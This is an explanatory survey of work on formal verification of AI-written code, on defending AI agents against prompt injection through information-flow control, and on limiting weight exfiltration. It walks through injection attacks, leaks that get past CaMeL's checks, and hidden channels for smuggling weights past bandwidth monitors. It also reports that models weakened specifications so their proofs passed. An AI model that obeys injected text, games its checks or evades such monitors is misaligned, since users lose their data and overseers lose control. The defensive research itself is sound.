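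Mathematicians have a similar advantage with famous theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any integer *n* greater than 2. The statement takes one line, and its meaning was never in dispute. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

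Most requirements on software are specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. An XML parser that silently dropped every second element would satisfy a theorem that the program never crashes, as would a sorting function that always returned the empty list.

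Even specifying that a program does not crash sometimes requires deciding what the program is for. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, worked on a Rust parser that first counts the entries it will need room for and then writes them. If the count is too low, a C program may write past the end of its allocated memory, which is how a real vulnerability, CVE-2024-53104, arose. Rust instead stops the program, which is called a panic. The company treats a panic on malformed input as the intended, safe behavior, so it wants to prove only that the parser never panics on well-formed input. Someone therefore has to define "well-formed", which requires knowing what the parser reads.

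To prove more than the absence of crashes, Anthropic needed a source for the specification. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, it used RFC 1950, the published standard for the format, and Claude proved that the code follows it. For Python, the usual reference is the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the language and proved that it follows a formal account of CPython's behavior. The proof doesn't show that this account matches CPython itself, so the team tested whether the two interpreters agree by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining programs, roughly 850, all differed because of known edge cases.

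### What "99 percent verified" meant

Keles argues that when people heard that an older project such as seL4 or CompCert was verified, they assumed its theorems were worth having, because no researcher would spend years and stake a reputation on a trivial one. Other experts had also reviewed these projects and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and effort is no longer a sign that anyone thought about the theorem.

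Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how far a success rate can mislead. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny a programmer states what a function must deliver in an *ensures* clause, also called a postcondition, and the verifier tries to prove it. A clause can refer to a predicate, a named condition that the programmer defines elsewhere. They distinguish three questions:

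1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function from the separate specification file? They call this binding.
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

A system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025 writes a solution in Dafny, verifies it, and translates it into Python. The system was rebuilt with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and run ten times on each problem in three collections of programming exercises. The best known of these is HumanEval, which has 164 problems.

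| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a bound postcondition | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 95 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved that these programs stop and that their operations are well defined. These guarantees are useful, and fairly close to the one Anthropic proved for libraries, but they don't show that the output is correct. Only 1,270 of the 1,625 accepted programs passed HumanEval+, a stricter set of tests for the same problems, so at least a fifth of the "verified" programs failed a test of their output.

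The 2025 system should not be blamed for this, as Vempaty and colleagues note. Its prompt never asked for postconditions, and the model imitated the example it was shown, a function without a postcondition followed by test cases that Dafny assumes will pass during verification and checks only when the program runs. The fault is in a metric that reports such programs simply as verified. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the prompt from the ability of the model, and the team tried only one model.

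The binding test is also purely syntactic. It checks whether a postcondition names a predicate from the specification file and ignores what the postcondition means. It would reject *r* = 2*x*, a correct postcondition for a function that doubles a number, because it names no such predicate, and it would accept a predicate that is always true. The 1.9 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many programs had a meaningful specification. The 5.3 percent is more reliable as an upper limit, because a program without any postcondition cannot have a meaningful one.

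### A maximum function that returns zero

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the difference between the second question and the third with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In simplified Dafny, a bad solution looks like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result) {
    result >= 0
}

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0
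}
```

The postcondition refers to *MaxCorrect*, so it passes the binding test. The verifier then has to show that 0 ≥ 0, and it accepts the program even though the function returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The specification would also reject the correct answer, −3, for the list [−5, −3, −7].

For lists with at least one element, a correct specification needs two conditions:

> *result* is in *nums*, and no element of *nums* is larger than *result*.

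The name *MaxCorrect* makes the bad version more dangerous, because someone skimming the function sees a clause that appears to guarantee the maximum and has no reason to look up the definition.

To measure how often such things happen, the team used VCG, its own system, in which one AI agent writes the specification, another writes the code, and a third works on the proof. VCG rejects any component that fails the binding test and translates the finished Dafny program into Rust. The team then ran tests that had been hidden from VCG on the programs in which every part had passed verification.

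In MBPP-Rust, a collection of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.5 percent) failed tests. In a second collection, from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could mistakes in the translation to Rust, in the code that runs the tests, or in the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause, so weak specifications may not account for all of them.

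Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, only 535 (41 percent) passed all four of VeriContest's own checks, two of which concern the specification. The rest had working code and accepted proofs, so they most likely failed because their specifications were too weak or too strict. A user could run these programs without noticing anything wrong, but would be mistaken to rely on the proofs for inputs that the tests did not cover.

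### Two kinds of mistake in a proof

Verifiers such as Dafny need the programmer to supply a specification of what the function must do and hints for the proof, such as an invariant for each loop. A mistake in a hint makes the proof fail, so the programmer finds out at once, but a mistake in the specification can let the proof succeed for code that doesn't do what the programmer intended.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models supply both. VeriFast verifies programs that create and link objects in memory, for which hints are especially laborious to write. In one example, a 16-line C function that adds a number to the end of a linked list needs 34 additional lines of text before VeriFast accepts it. The researchers took 303 functions from 60 programs, ten of which they wrote themselves so that no model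 could have seen them in training. They compared ten models and eight ways of prompting on a small sample, then ran the three best models on the full set.

VeriFast accepted 31.4 percent of the results. In the failures the team analyzed, 94 percent of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax, and few came from faulty general reasoning. These errors are harmless because VeriFast reports them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, so the success rate is probably out of date.

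They also measured how often the models preserved the intended behavior, which is more relevant to specifications. The models did so in the C code in 91 percent of cases and in the pre- and postconditions in 92 percent. (A precondition states what a function may assume about its input.) In the remaining cases, a model had changed the program or the statement it was supposed to prove. Not every such change makes the proof easier, but a verifier can't detect one that does. If a person has already written the statement, it is easy to compare it with the one in the finished proof and reject the proof if the two differ.

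That comparison can't help if the original statement was weak. The linked-list function's precondition is that the list it receives has no cycles, and its postcondition is that the list it returns has none. A function that returned the old list unchanged instead of adding the number would satisfy this specification. The postcondition is adequate for memory safety, which the example is meant to illustrate, but a reader who saw only "verified" next to a function called *append_tail* would also expect it to add the number.

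Models now often write the statement to be proved as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this excellent bug-finding but deny that it settles whether the code is correct. When a model infers the code's purpose from the code itself, a mistake that looks deliberate can end up in the specification, and the proof will then confirm that the code meets that faulty specification.

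### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program. VeriContest does this with a check called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and should return yes if the output is correct and no otherwise. For the list [5, 3, 7], the bad version of *MaxCorrect* returns yes for 7, which is correct, but also for 0, which is incorrect, so the test reveals the flaw.

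The choice of wrong outputs matters. Suppose the specification requires only that no element be larger than the result. It rejects 0 and 5 but accepts 8, which isn't in the list. If the specification requires only that the result be in the list, it rejects 8 but accepts 5. Both of these incomplete specifications would pass a test whose only wrong output was 0. The method also needs a postcondition that a computer can evaluate, which rules out some conditions on infinitely many values.

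Vempaty and colleagues describe several other checks:

- AxDafny, another system for writing verified Dafny programs, looks for missing postconditions, for postconditions that are trivially true, and for commands that tell Dafny to skip a proof. A language model then reviews the program for other ways of cheating.
- Clover compares the code, the specification and the tests with each other, on the theory that a mistake in one will usually conflict with the others.
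- The VCG team is working on turning the examples in a problem description into small theorems that the specification must satisfy, such as that 7 is an acceptable result for [5, 3, 7].

The binding test takes less than a hundredth of a second per component, so there is little reason to omit such a check. Tests of meaning require more resources but address the more serious problem. Deliberately damaging the code, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet, complements these tests because it needs no list of wrong outputs.

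All of these checks work best for tasks like finding a maximum, where people can easily tell right outputs from wrong ones. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can define what the engine must do, but there is no formula for a good seat, only guidelines, user demands and taste. Engineers can still prove particular properties of such software, for instance that it doesn't crash, but Keles doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for it.

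## Keeping private data from leaking through an agent

There is no formula for a good email assistant, but nearly everyone who gives an AI agent access to an inbox wants it to keep private data from people who aren't entitled to it, whatever the task. The seL4 kernel can't guarantee this once one component has access to both the inbox and the network. Training models to ignore injected instructions doesn't guarantee it either. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks always got past a combination of two such training methods and defeated 12 other defenses about as easily.

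Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich and FIDES from Microsoft, leave the model unchanged and put ordinary code between it and its tools. The code records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then uses that record to allow or block tool calls. It does not try to recognize attacks. Researchers call this approach information-flow control.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

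Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The secrecy label lists the people who may read it. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. When an agent combines *x* with *y*, the labels combine too:

> readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
>
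> *x* with *y* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may then read a summary of both. If either document contains an untrusted paragraph, the whole summary is untrusted. Likewise, a language model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

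Before a tool call, FIDES can check two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** no untrusted data influenced the decision to make this call.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data is among its readers.

These conditions are easy to enforce, but they would severely limit an ordinary agent. Once it has read one email from a stranger, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so it can no longer pay a bill or change a booking. Both systems avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

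### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Send Ben a summary of the notes from Monday's budget meeting." Only Ana and Ben may read the notes. Somebody has pasted a supplier's email into them, and the email includes an instruction for AI assistants to send the notes to an address outside the company.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the first model, the planner, sees Ana's request but no outside data. It writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python, which for this request might be:

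```
notes = read_document("Budget meeting, Monday")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Ben", body=summary)
```

The other model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes the data along. Because the planner finished the program before the notes were opened, the injected line cannot add a step. If the quarantined model obeys the line, the worst outcome is a bad summary, which still goes to Ben.

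This protects the sequence of steps but not the data that pass through them. Had Ana asked the agent to send the summary to whoever took the notes, the program would need another line:

```
recipient = quarantined_model("Who took these notes?", notes)
```

Now the injected text can make the quarantined model return the outside address, and the unchanged program would send the summary there. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call and these records and returns "allow" or "deny". An email policy might deny any call whose recipient is not a permitted reader of the text. The interpreter would then block this email because the outsider is not a permitted reader of the summary.

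### FIDES and the hidden variables

FIDES plans one step at a time, which lets the planner react to what it finds. When a tool returns data with more restrictive labels than anything the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about it. It can also read the contents itself, but from then on its decisions carry the contents' labels.

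In the experiments by Costa and colleagues, the email policy allowed a call if the flow was permitted or if the call was a trusted action. It treated any message containing an untrusted link as a forbidden flow. Ana's original request would go as follows, where "context" means everything the planner has read.

| Step | Context | Data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana makes her request | Trusted, public | None yet | None needed |
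| 2. The planner fetches the notes | Trusted, public | Notes: untrusted, readers Ana and Ben | Allowed, and FIDES hides the notes |
| 3. The quarantined model summarizes the notes | Trusted, public | Summary: untrusted, readers Ana and Ben | Allowed, and FIDES hides the summary |
| 4. The planner emails the summary to Ben | Trusted, public | Summary, labeled as in step 3 | Allowed, because Ben is a reader |

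If the planner opens the notes at step 3 instead, its context becomes untrusted, with only Ana and Ben as readers. If it then follows the injected line and tries to email the notes to the outsider, FIDES blocks the email because the flow is not permitted (the outsider is not a reader) and the call is not a trusted action (untrusted text influenced it). The planner can still write to Ben, who may read everything in the context.

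Some tasks, such as "If the notes mention a follow-up meeting, put it in my calendar," require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and add this restriction to the label. A company can then let the planner act on such answers, since a single bit cannot carry an instruction. But the injected text could still change the answer from yes to no.

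### What the designers proved

The theorem about FIDES concerns a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one run of the agent, starting from stored data *s*₁, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls it made. Explicit secrecy requires that

> if *s*₁ and *s*₂ agree on all public data, then *g*(*s*₁) and *g*(*s*₂) also agree on all public data.

Noninterference would rerun the agent from *s*₂, where it might make different calls, whereas explicit secrecy only repeats the calls from the first run. Suppose an agent posts "hello" on a public page if Ana's salary is above a certain level and otherwise posts nothing. Anyone who sees the page learns something about her salary, yet explicit secrecy holds because the word "hello" does not come from the salary. Costa and colleagues accept this because, they argue, noninterference would in practice forbid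 any publicly visible action after the agent has called a tool that might read a secret. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets, and it treats the language model as deterministic.

CaMeL came with no comparable theorem. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, studied its interpreter and found leaks that a proof would have ruled out. One has this form:

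```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 10000:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
if b:
    send_email(to="outsider", body="hello")
```

CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when an assignment that depends on a secret actually runs. If the balance is 20,000, *a* becomes false and secret, and the program skips the assignment to *b*, so *b* stays true and public and the email goes out. If the balance is 5,000, *b* becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider can tell the two cases apart. The leak occurs because a monitor observes only one of the two paths, a difficulty that Sabelfeld and Myers described.

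An attacker can't simply insert this program, because CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text. The program would have to come from a careless or compromised planner. Garby and colleagues report a flaw that seems more likely to matter in practice. When a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, as programs very often do, CaMeL treats the value as trusted. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

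Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. They proved a form of noninterference in Lean for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of what an observer sees under two different secrets, and let *d* be the probability that a run never finishes, for instance because a check stopped it. Then

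> distance(μ, ν) ≤ (*d*(μ) + *d*(ν)) / 2,

where the distance is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. If every run finishes, the distance is zero and the observer learns nothing about the secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It injects instructions into the data that tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

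With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues got these counts by inspecting the successful attacks by hand and removing those that the benchmark had misjudged or that their policies did not aim to stop. The zero also depends partly on how they labeled the data. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company that deploys FIDES will not have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

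The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

FIDES recovers much of the performance lost to the checks in banking and Slack. Average performance over the four settings still falls from 84 percent to 61, a loss its designers call modest. Some of this loss is unavoidable because in more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to choose its actions based on data it has looked up, for example by following instructions in a file. The policy is meant to prevent this when the data are untrusted. FIDES also takes more time and tokens, because every question to the quarantined model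 is an extra step. Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce this overhead.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 percent for an unprotected agent, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all the attacks. In a later, less favorable test, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. It completed 67 percent of the runs with its policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. They were comparing it with their own system, and 16 tasks leave a wide margin of error, but the drop fits what happened to the ordinary agent in the table.

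They also worked out how much the labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack, the attack could hardly succeed against any agent that plans in advance, because the plan for the task contains no step the attacker could use. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels, so a high score on the whole set is weak evidence that a system tracks data correctly.

Their own agent, Randori, completed 75 percent of the banking runs using GPT-5.2 with the agent's checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori tests each plan on simulated data before using the real account, and its planner can mark certain data, such as the contents of a bill, as trusted in advance. Without this option, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 percent with one model and from 65 to 54 percent with another.

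The attacks in AgentDojo are now too weak to reveal much about the best models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5, with no protection, resisted all 949 attacks in their version of the benchmark. They warn against concluding that it is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods have broken through the defenses of every frontier model in a large public test. The success of these adaptive attacks is the best argument for systems like CaMeL and FIDES, whose guarantees don't depend on how the injected text is worded.

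### Several agents, and agents that click

A system of agents can leak private data even when each agent is protected individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent delegates work to a database agent and a messaging agent, with CaMeL protecting all three. A user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contains an injected line. The line never reaches the coordinator's planner, but the coordinator's program puts the database result into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner then follows the line as an instruction, and the agent emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

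Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the labels with the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The experiments used no data policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the plan.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the planner fixed its plan before seeing the data, and the plan lacked a step that turned out to be necessary.

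The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

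An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to make such an agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Policies on labels are hard to apply to this kind of agent. An email has a recipient and a text, each with its own labels, but a click at a given point on the screen may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there.

### Who decides what may be released

Ana might reasonably want the summary to go to Carla, who is not on the list of readers, but noninterference would forbid this. Useful work often requires declassification, which is the deliberate, permitted release of secret information, and somebody has to say which releases are allowed. FIDES's email policy allows the release to Carla because the planner chose it without reading any untrusted text, so the choice presumably reflects Ana's request.

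This presumption can fail. The planner may misunderstand Ana and pick the wrong Carla. The policy in the experiments also ignored the labels of a call's arguments when it decided whether an action was trusted. If Ana asks the agent to write to whoever took the notes, the planner can pass the recipient's address in a variable without reading it. Under that policy, the email would go to the outsider. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient, which would stop the email but would also block the same request when the address is genuine.

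The system also needs a way to assign labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a company could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after software that detects injected instructions has cleared it, but they warn that this weakens the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the detector would get a malicious document labeled as trusted.

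When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it. Many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action, and people who see such requests all day start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft therefore measured how many approvals an agent needs. Their system, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but gives the planner the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals for all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 37. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73 percent compared with 76 percent for FIDES. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 percent.

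Prudentia also lets the user endorse data, or declare it trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, Ana can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if she overlooks an injected line in the email, the planner may act on it without asking her again. The experiments assumed that users would catch every attack, so they measured how often people have to decide but not how well they do it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar one-time release for secret data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on who receives the data and why.

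### False text

An outsider can also do harm without causing any forbidden flow. The supplier's email in Ana's notes could claim that the meeting approved a price increase. The quarantined model would put this in the summary, and Ben would receive a false statement that he is entitled to read. One attack in AgentDojo makes the agent recommend a particular hotel as "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES does not stop it, and Costa and colleagues did not count it as a successful attack. They argue that the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an application can warn the user or hide the text. However, an assistant that summarizes email would be of little use if it hid all such text.

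In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent was doing what the user had asked, and a label cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one. CaMeL's designers exclude the same case from the attacks they aim to prevent. Garby and colleagues note that four separately developed systems failed on cases of this kind or excluded them, and they regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general. The argument is convincing, because the rules apply to where text comes from, while the harm here depends on whether the text is true.

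### Permitted addresses and permitted flows

A cheaper and more common precaution is to give the agent a list of network addresses it may contact and block all others. An engineer can specify this exactly:

> Every request the agent sends goes to an address on the list.

This is a safety property, and a few lines of code can enforce it. Even when it holds, private data can reach an attacker, because an address identifies a machine but doesn't show who can read what arrives there.

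In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a leak of this kind in Anthropic's Claude. Claude could run code in an environment that could contact only a short list of addresses, which included Anthropic's own service for developers. Injected text could make Claude upload a user's file to that service under the attacker's account, using only requests to permitted addresses. The attacker could then download the file.

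A rule about flows would have to treat the owner of the receiving account as a reader of whatever Claude uploads. FIDES can express such a rule, but only if whoever connects the upload tool knows that the account matters and labels it accordingly. FIDES's email policy has a rule about untrusted links that deals with a similar case. A message sent only to permitted readers can still contain a link to an attacker's server, with private data written into the link. Anyone who opens the link sends the data to the attacker.

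Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), criticizes homemade lists of permitted actions because they "fail silently" when someone slips an instruction into an email or a tool result. A list of permitted addresses is still useful alongside labels, since it limits where mislabeled data can go.

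An agent can still leak data when the labels are correct and the list is short. If it fetches one of two permitted public pages depending on something in Ana's inbox, it reveals one bit to anyone who can see which page it fetched. It can reveal more by repeating this or by varying the time between requests, much like the service in Lampson's confinement problem. Explicit secrecy counts neither the choice of page nor the timing as a leak.

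## Limiting how much of a model's weights can leave

Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels that nobody can close. This protects large secrets better than small ones. A few leaked bits can reveal a diagnosis, but they are of little use to someone trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which fill terabytes. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and the owner cannot get the weights back.

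A server that satisfied noninterference could not answer anybody, because every answer a model gives depends on its weights. A company can instead limit how much data leaves the server, since weights are very large and text is small. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) works out this idea in detail. "At most one terabyte leaves in any 24 hours" is a safety property, so a program can enforce it by counting the outgoing data, without comparing runs.

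### The minimum time for a theft

Suppose an attacker controls every computer in a data center and has an accomplice outside. If the accomplice receives *m* bits, there are 2^*m* messages they could form, so the accomplice can end up with at most 2^*m* different files. If the missing part of the weights amounts to *n* random bits, it has 2^*n* possible values, and the chance of ending up with the right one is at most

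> 2^*m* / 2^*n* = 2^(*m* − *n*).

When *m* is only ten bits short of *n*, this is already below one in a thousand. Practically all *n* bits therefore have to get out, and a limit on the rate sets a minimum time:

> time ≥ *S* / (*k* × *R*),

where *S* is the size of what the thief still needs, *k* is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and *R* is the permitted rate. The bound holds however clever the attacker is, provided that the limit covers everything that can carry information.

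*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) uses round figures of 1 terabyte for both a frontier model and the text that OpenAI produces in a day, so sending out the weights would take at least one day. The company can gain time by compressing its answers before they reach the limit and decompressing them outside. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced chatbot answers to 18 percent of their size with a general language model, and to 9 percent with versions adapted to particular topics. But Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that a thief can also compress the weights, up to 16-fold with little loss if the compression only has to suit a theft.

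| What the thief needs | Size to send | Permitted per day | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| Whole model, answers compressed to 18% | 1 TB | 180 GB | 5.6 days |
| Whole model, answers compressed to 9% | 1 TB | 90 GB | 11 days |
| The same, weights compressed 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 90 GB | 17 hours |
| Private adapter for a public model | 100 MB | 1 GB | 2.4 hours |

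An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a company trains for an existing model. If the model is public, a thief can download it and has to steal only the adapter. In the extreme case, the thief has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights and needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes long, too small for any practical bandwidth limit to stop.

These figures are rough. A model that its owner already stores in compressed form would probably not shrink another 16-fold. A commenter on the 2026 post estimated 1 to 10 TB for a model and 1 to 10 TB for the daily text from one data center, so the minimum time could be from 2.4 hours to ten days if neither side compresses anything. The limit also has to leave room for busy periods. If the limit is twice the average traffic, an attacker can use half of it on an average day without displacing any customer's answer.

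Greenblatt's own example was more favorable because he expected models to grow to 100 TB. Such a model could write a short book for everyone on Earth, and if compression reduced each token (a word or part of one) to 0.1 bits, the books would total about 10 TB. But experiments with small models had only compressed text to below 1 bit per token, and at 1 bit the books would be as large as the model. He gave upload limits about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to favor smaller models.

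### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of protections first applied to Claude Opus 4. It called them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic) and said its systems could block suspicious transfers when bandwidth use was unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate the minimum time a theft would take. Anthropic said that setting the limits had also been useful because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

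In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable security measures, but claimed only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The next report listed them again, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten measures without identifying which six. In both reports, the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack. This is unfortunate because a bandwidth limit should be most useful against attackers who have broken through every other defense, as long as they can't switch it off.

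### Recomputing the server's answers

A company can't set the limit lower than the volume of answers its customers need. An attacker who controls the server could hide weights in those answers by choosing among words that would all read naturally, and a gateway that only counts bytes wouldn't detect it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that the answers are what the model would have produced.

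A language model gives every possible next token a score, and ordinary code then picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same model, text and seed can repeat the choice. One common method is

> chosen token = the token *i* with the largest value of *score*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the random number that the seed produces for token *i*, and *T* is a setting that controls how much chance matters. The check has four steps:

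1. A trusted system logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the question and answer together. This gives the scores at every position in one pass, and costs much less than generating the answer again.
4. At each position, it works out which token the seed should have selected and compares it with the one the server sent.

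Even on an honest server, the two can differ, so a single difference does not expose an attacker. Computers round numbers, and different machines add them up in different orders, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either may be chosen. This affects about 2 percent of positions. The verification server therefore estimates how likely rounding is to have produced the token it received, and accepts the token if this is likely enough. If *a* tokens are acceptable at some position, an attacker's choice there conveys at most log₂ *a* bits, which is 0 bits for one token and 1 bit for two. A token that fails the test counts as "suspicious" if it is among roughly the eight that the model scored highest, and can then carry up to 3 bits. Any other token that fails counts as "dangerous" and can carry about 16 bits.

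Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity remains available for hidden data, so stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes a server that can send any token. Such a server would produce gibberish, which simpler filters can catch. A careful attacker would already avoid this, so the check would slow that attacker by a smaller factor.

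The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check labels dangerous, is below 1 percent according to the paper's abstract and 0.01 percent according to its main text. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 percent means a false alarm in about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 1 percent means a false alarm in nearly all of them. Both figures are measurements. The paper's most general theorem gives an upper bound on false alarms, but the bound is above 100 percent, and so uninformative, for any threshold that restricts the attacker at all.

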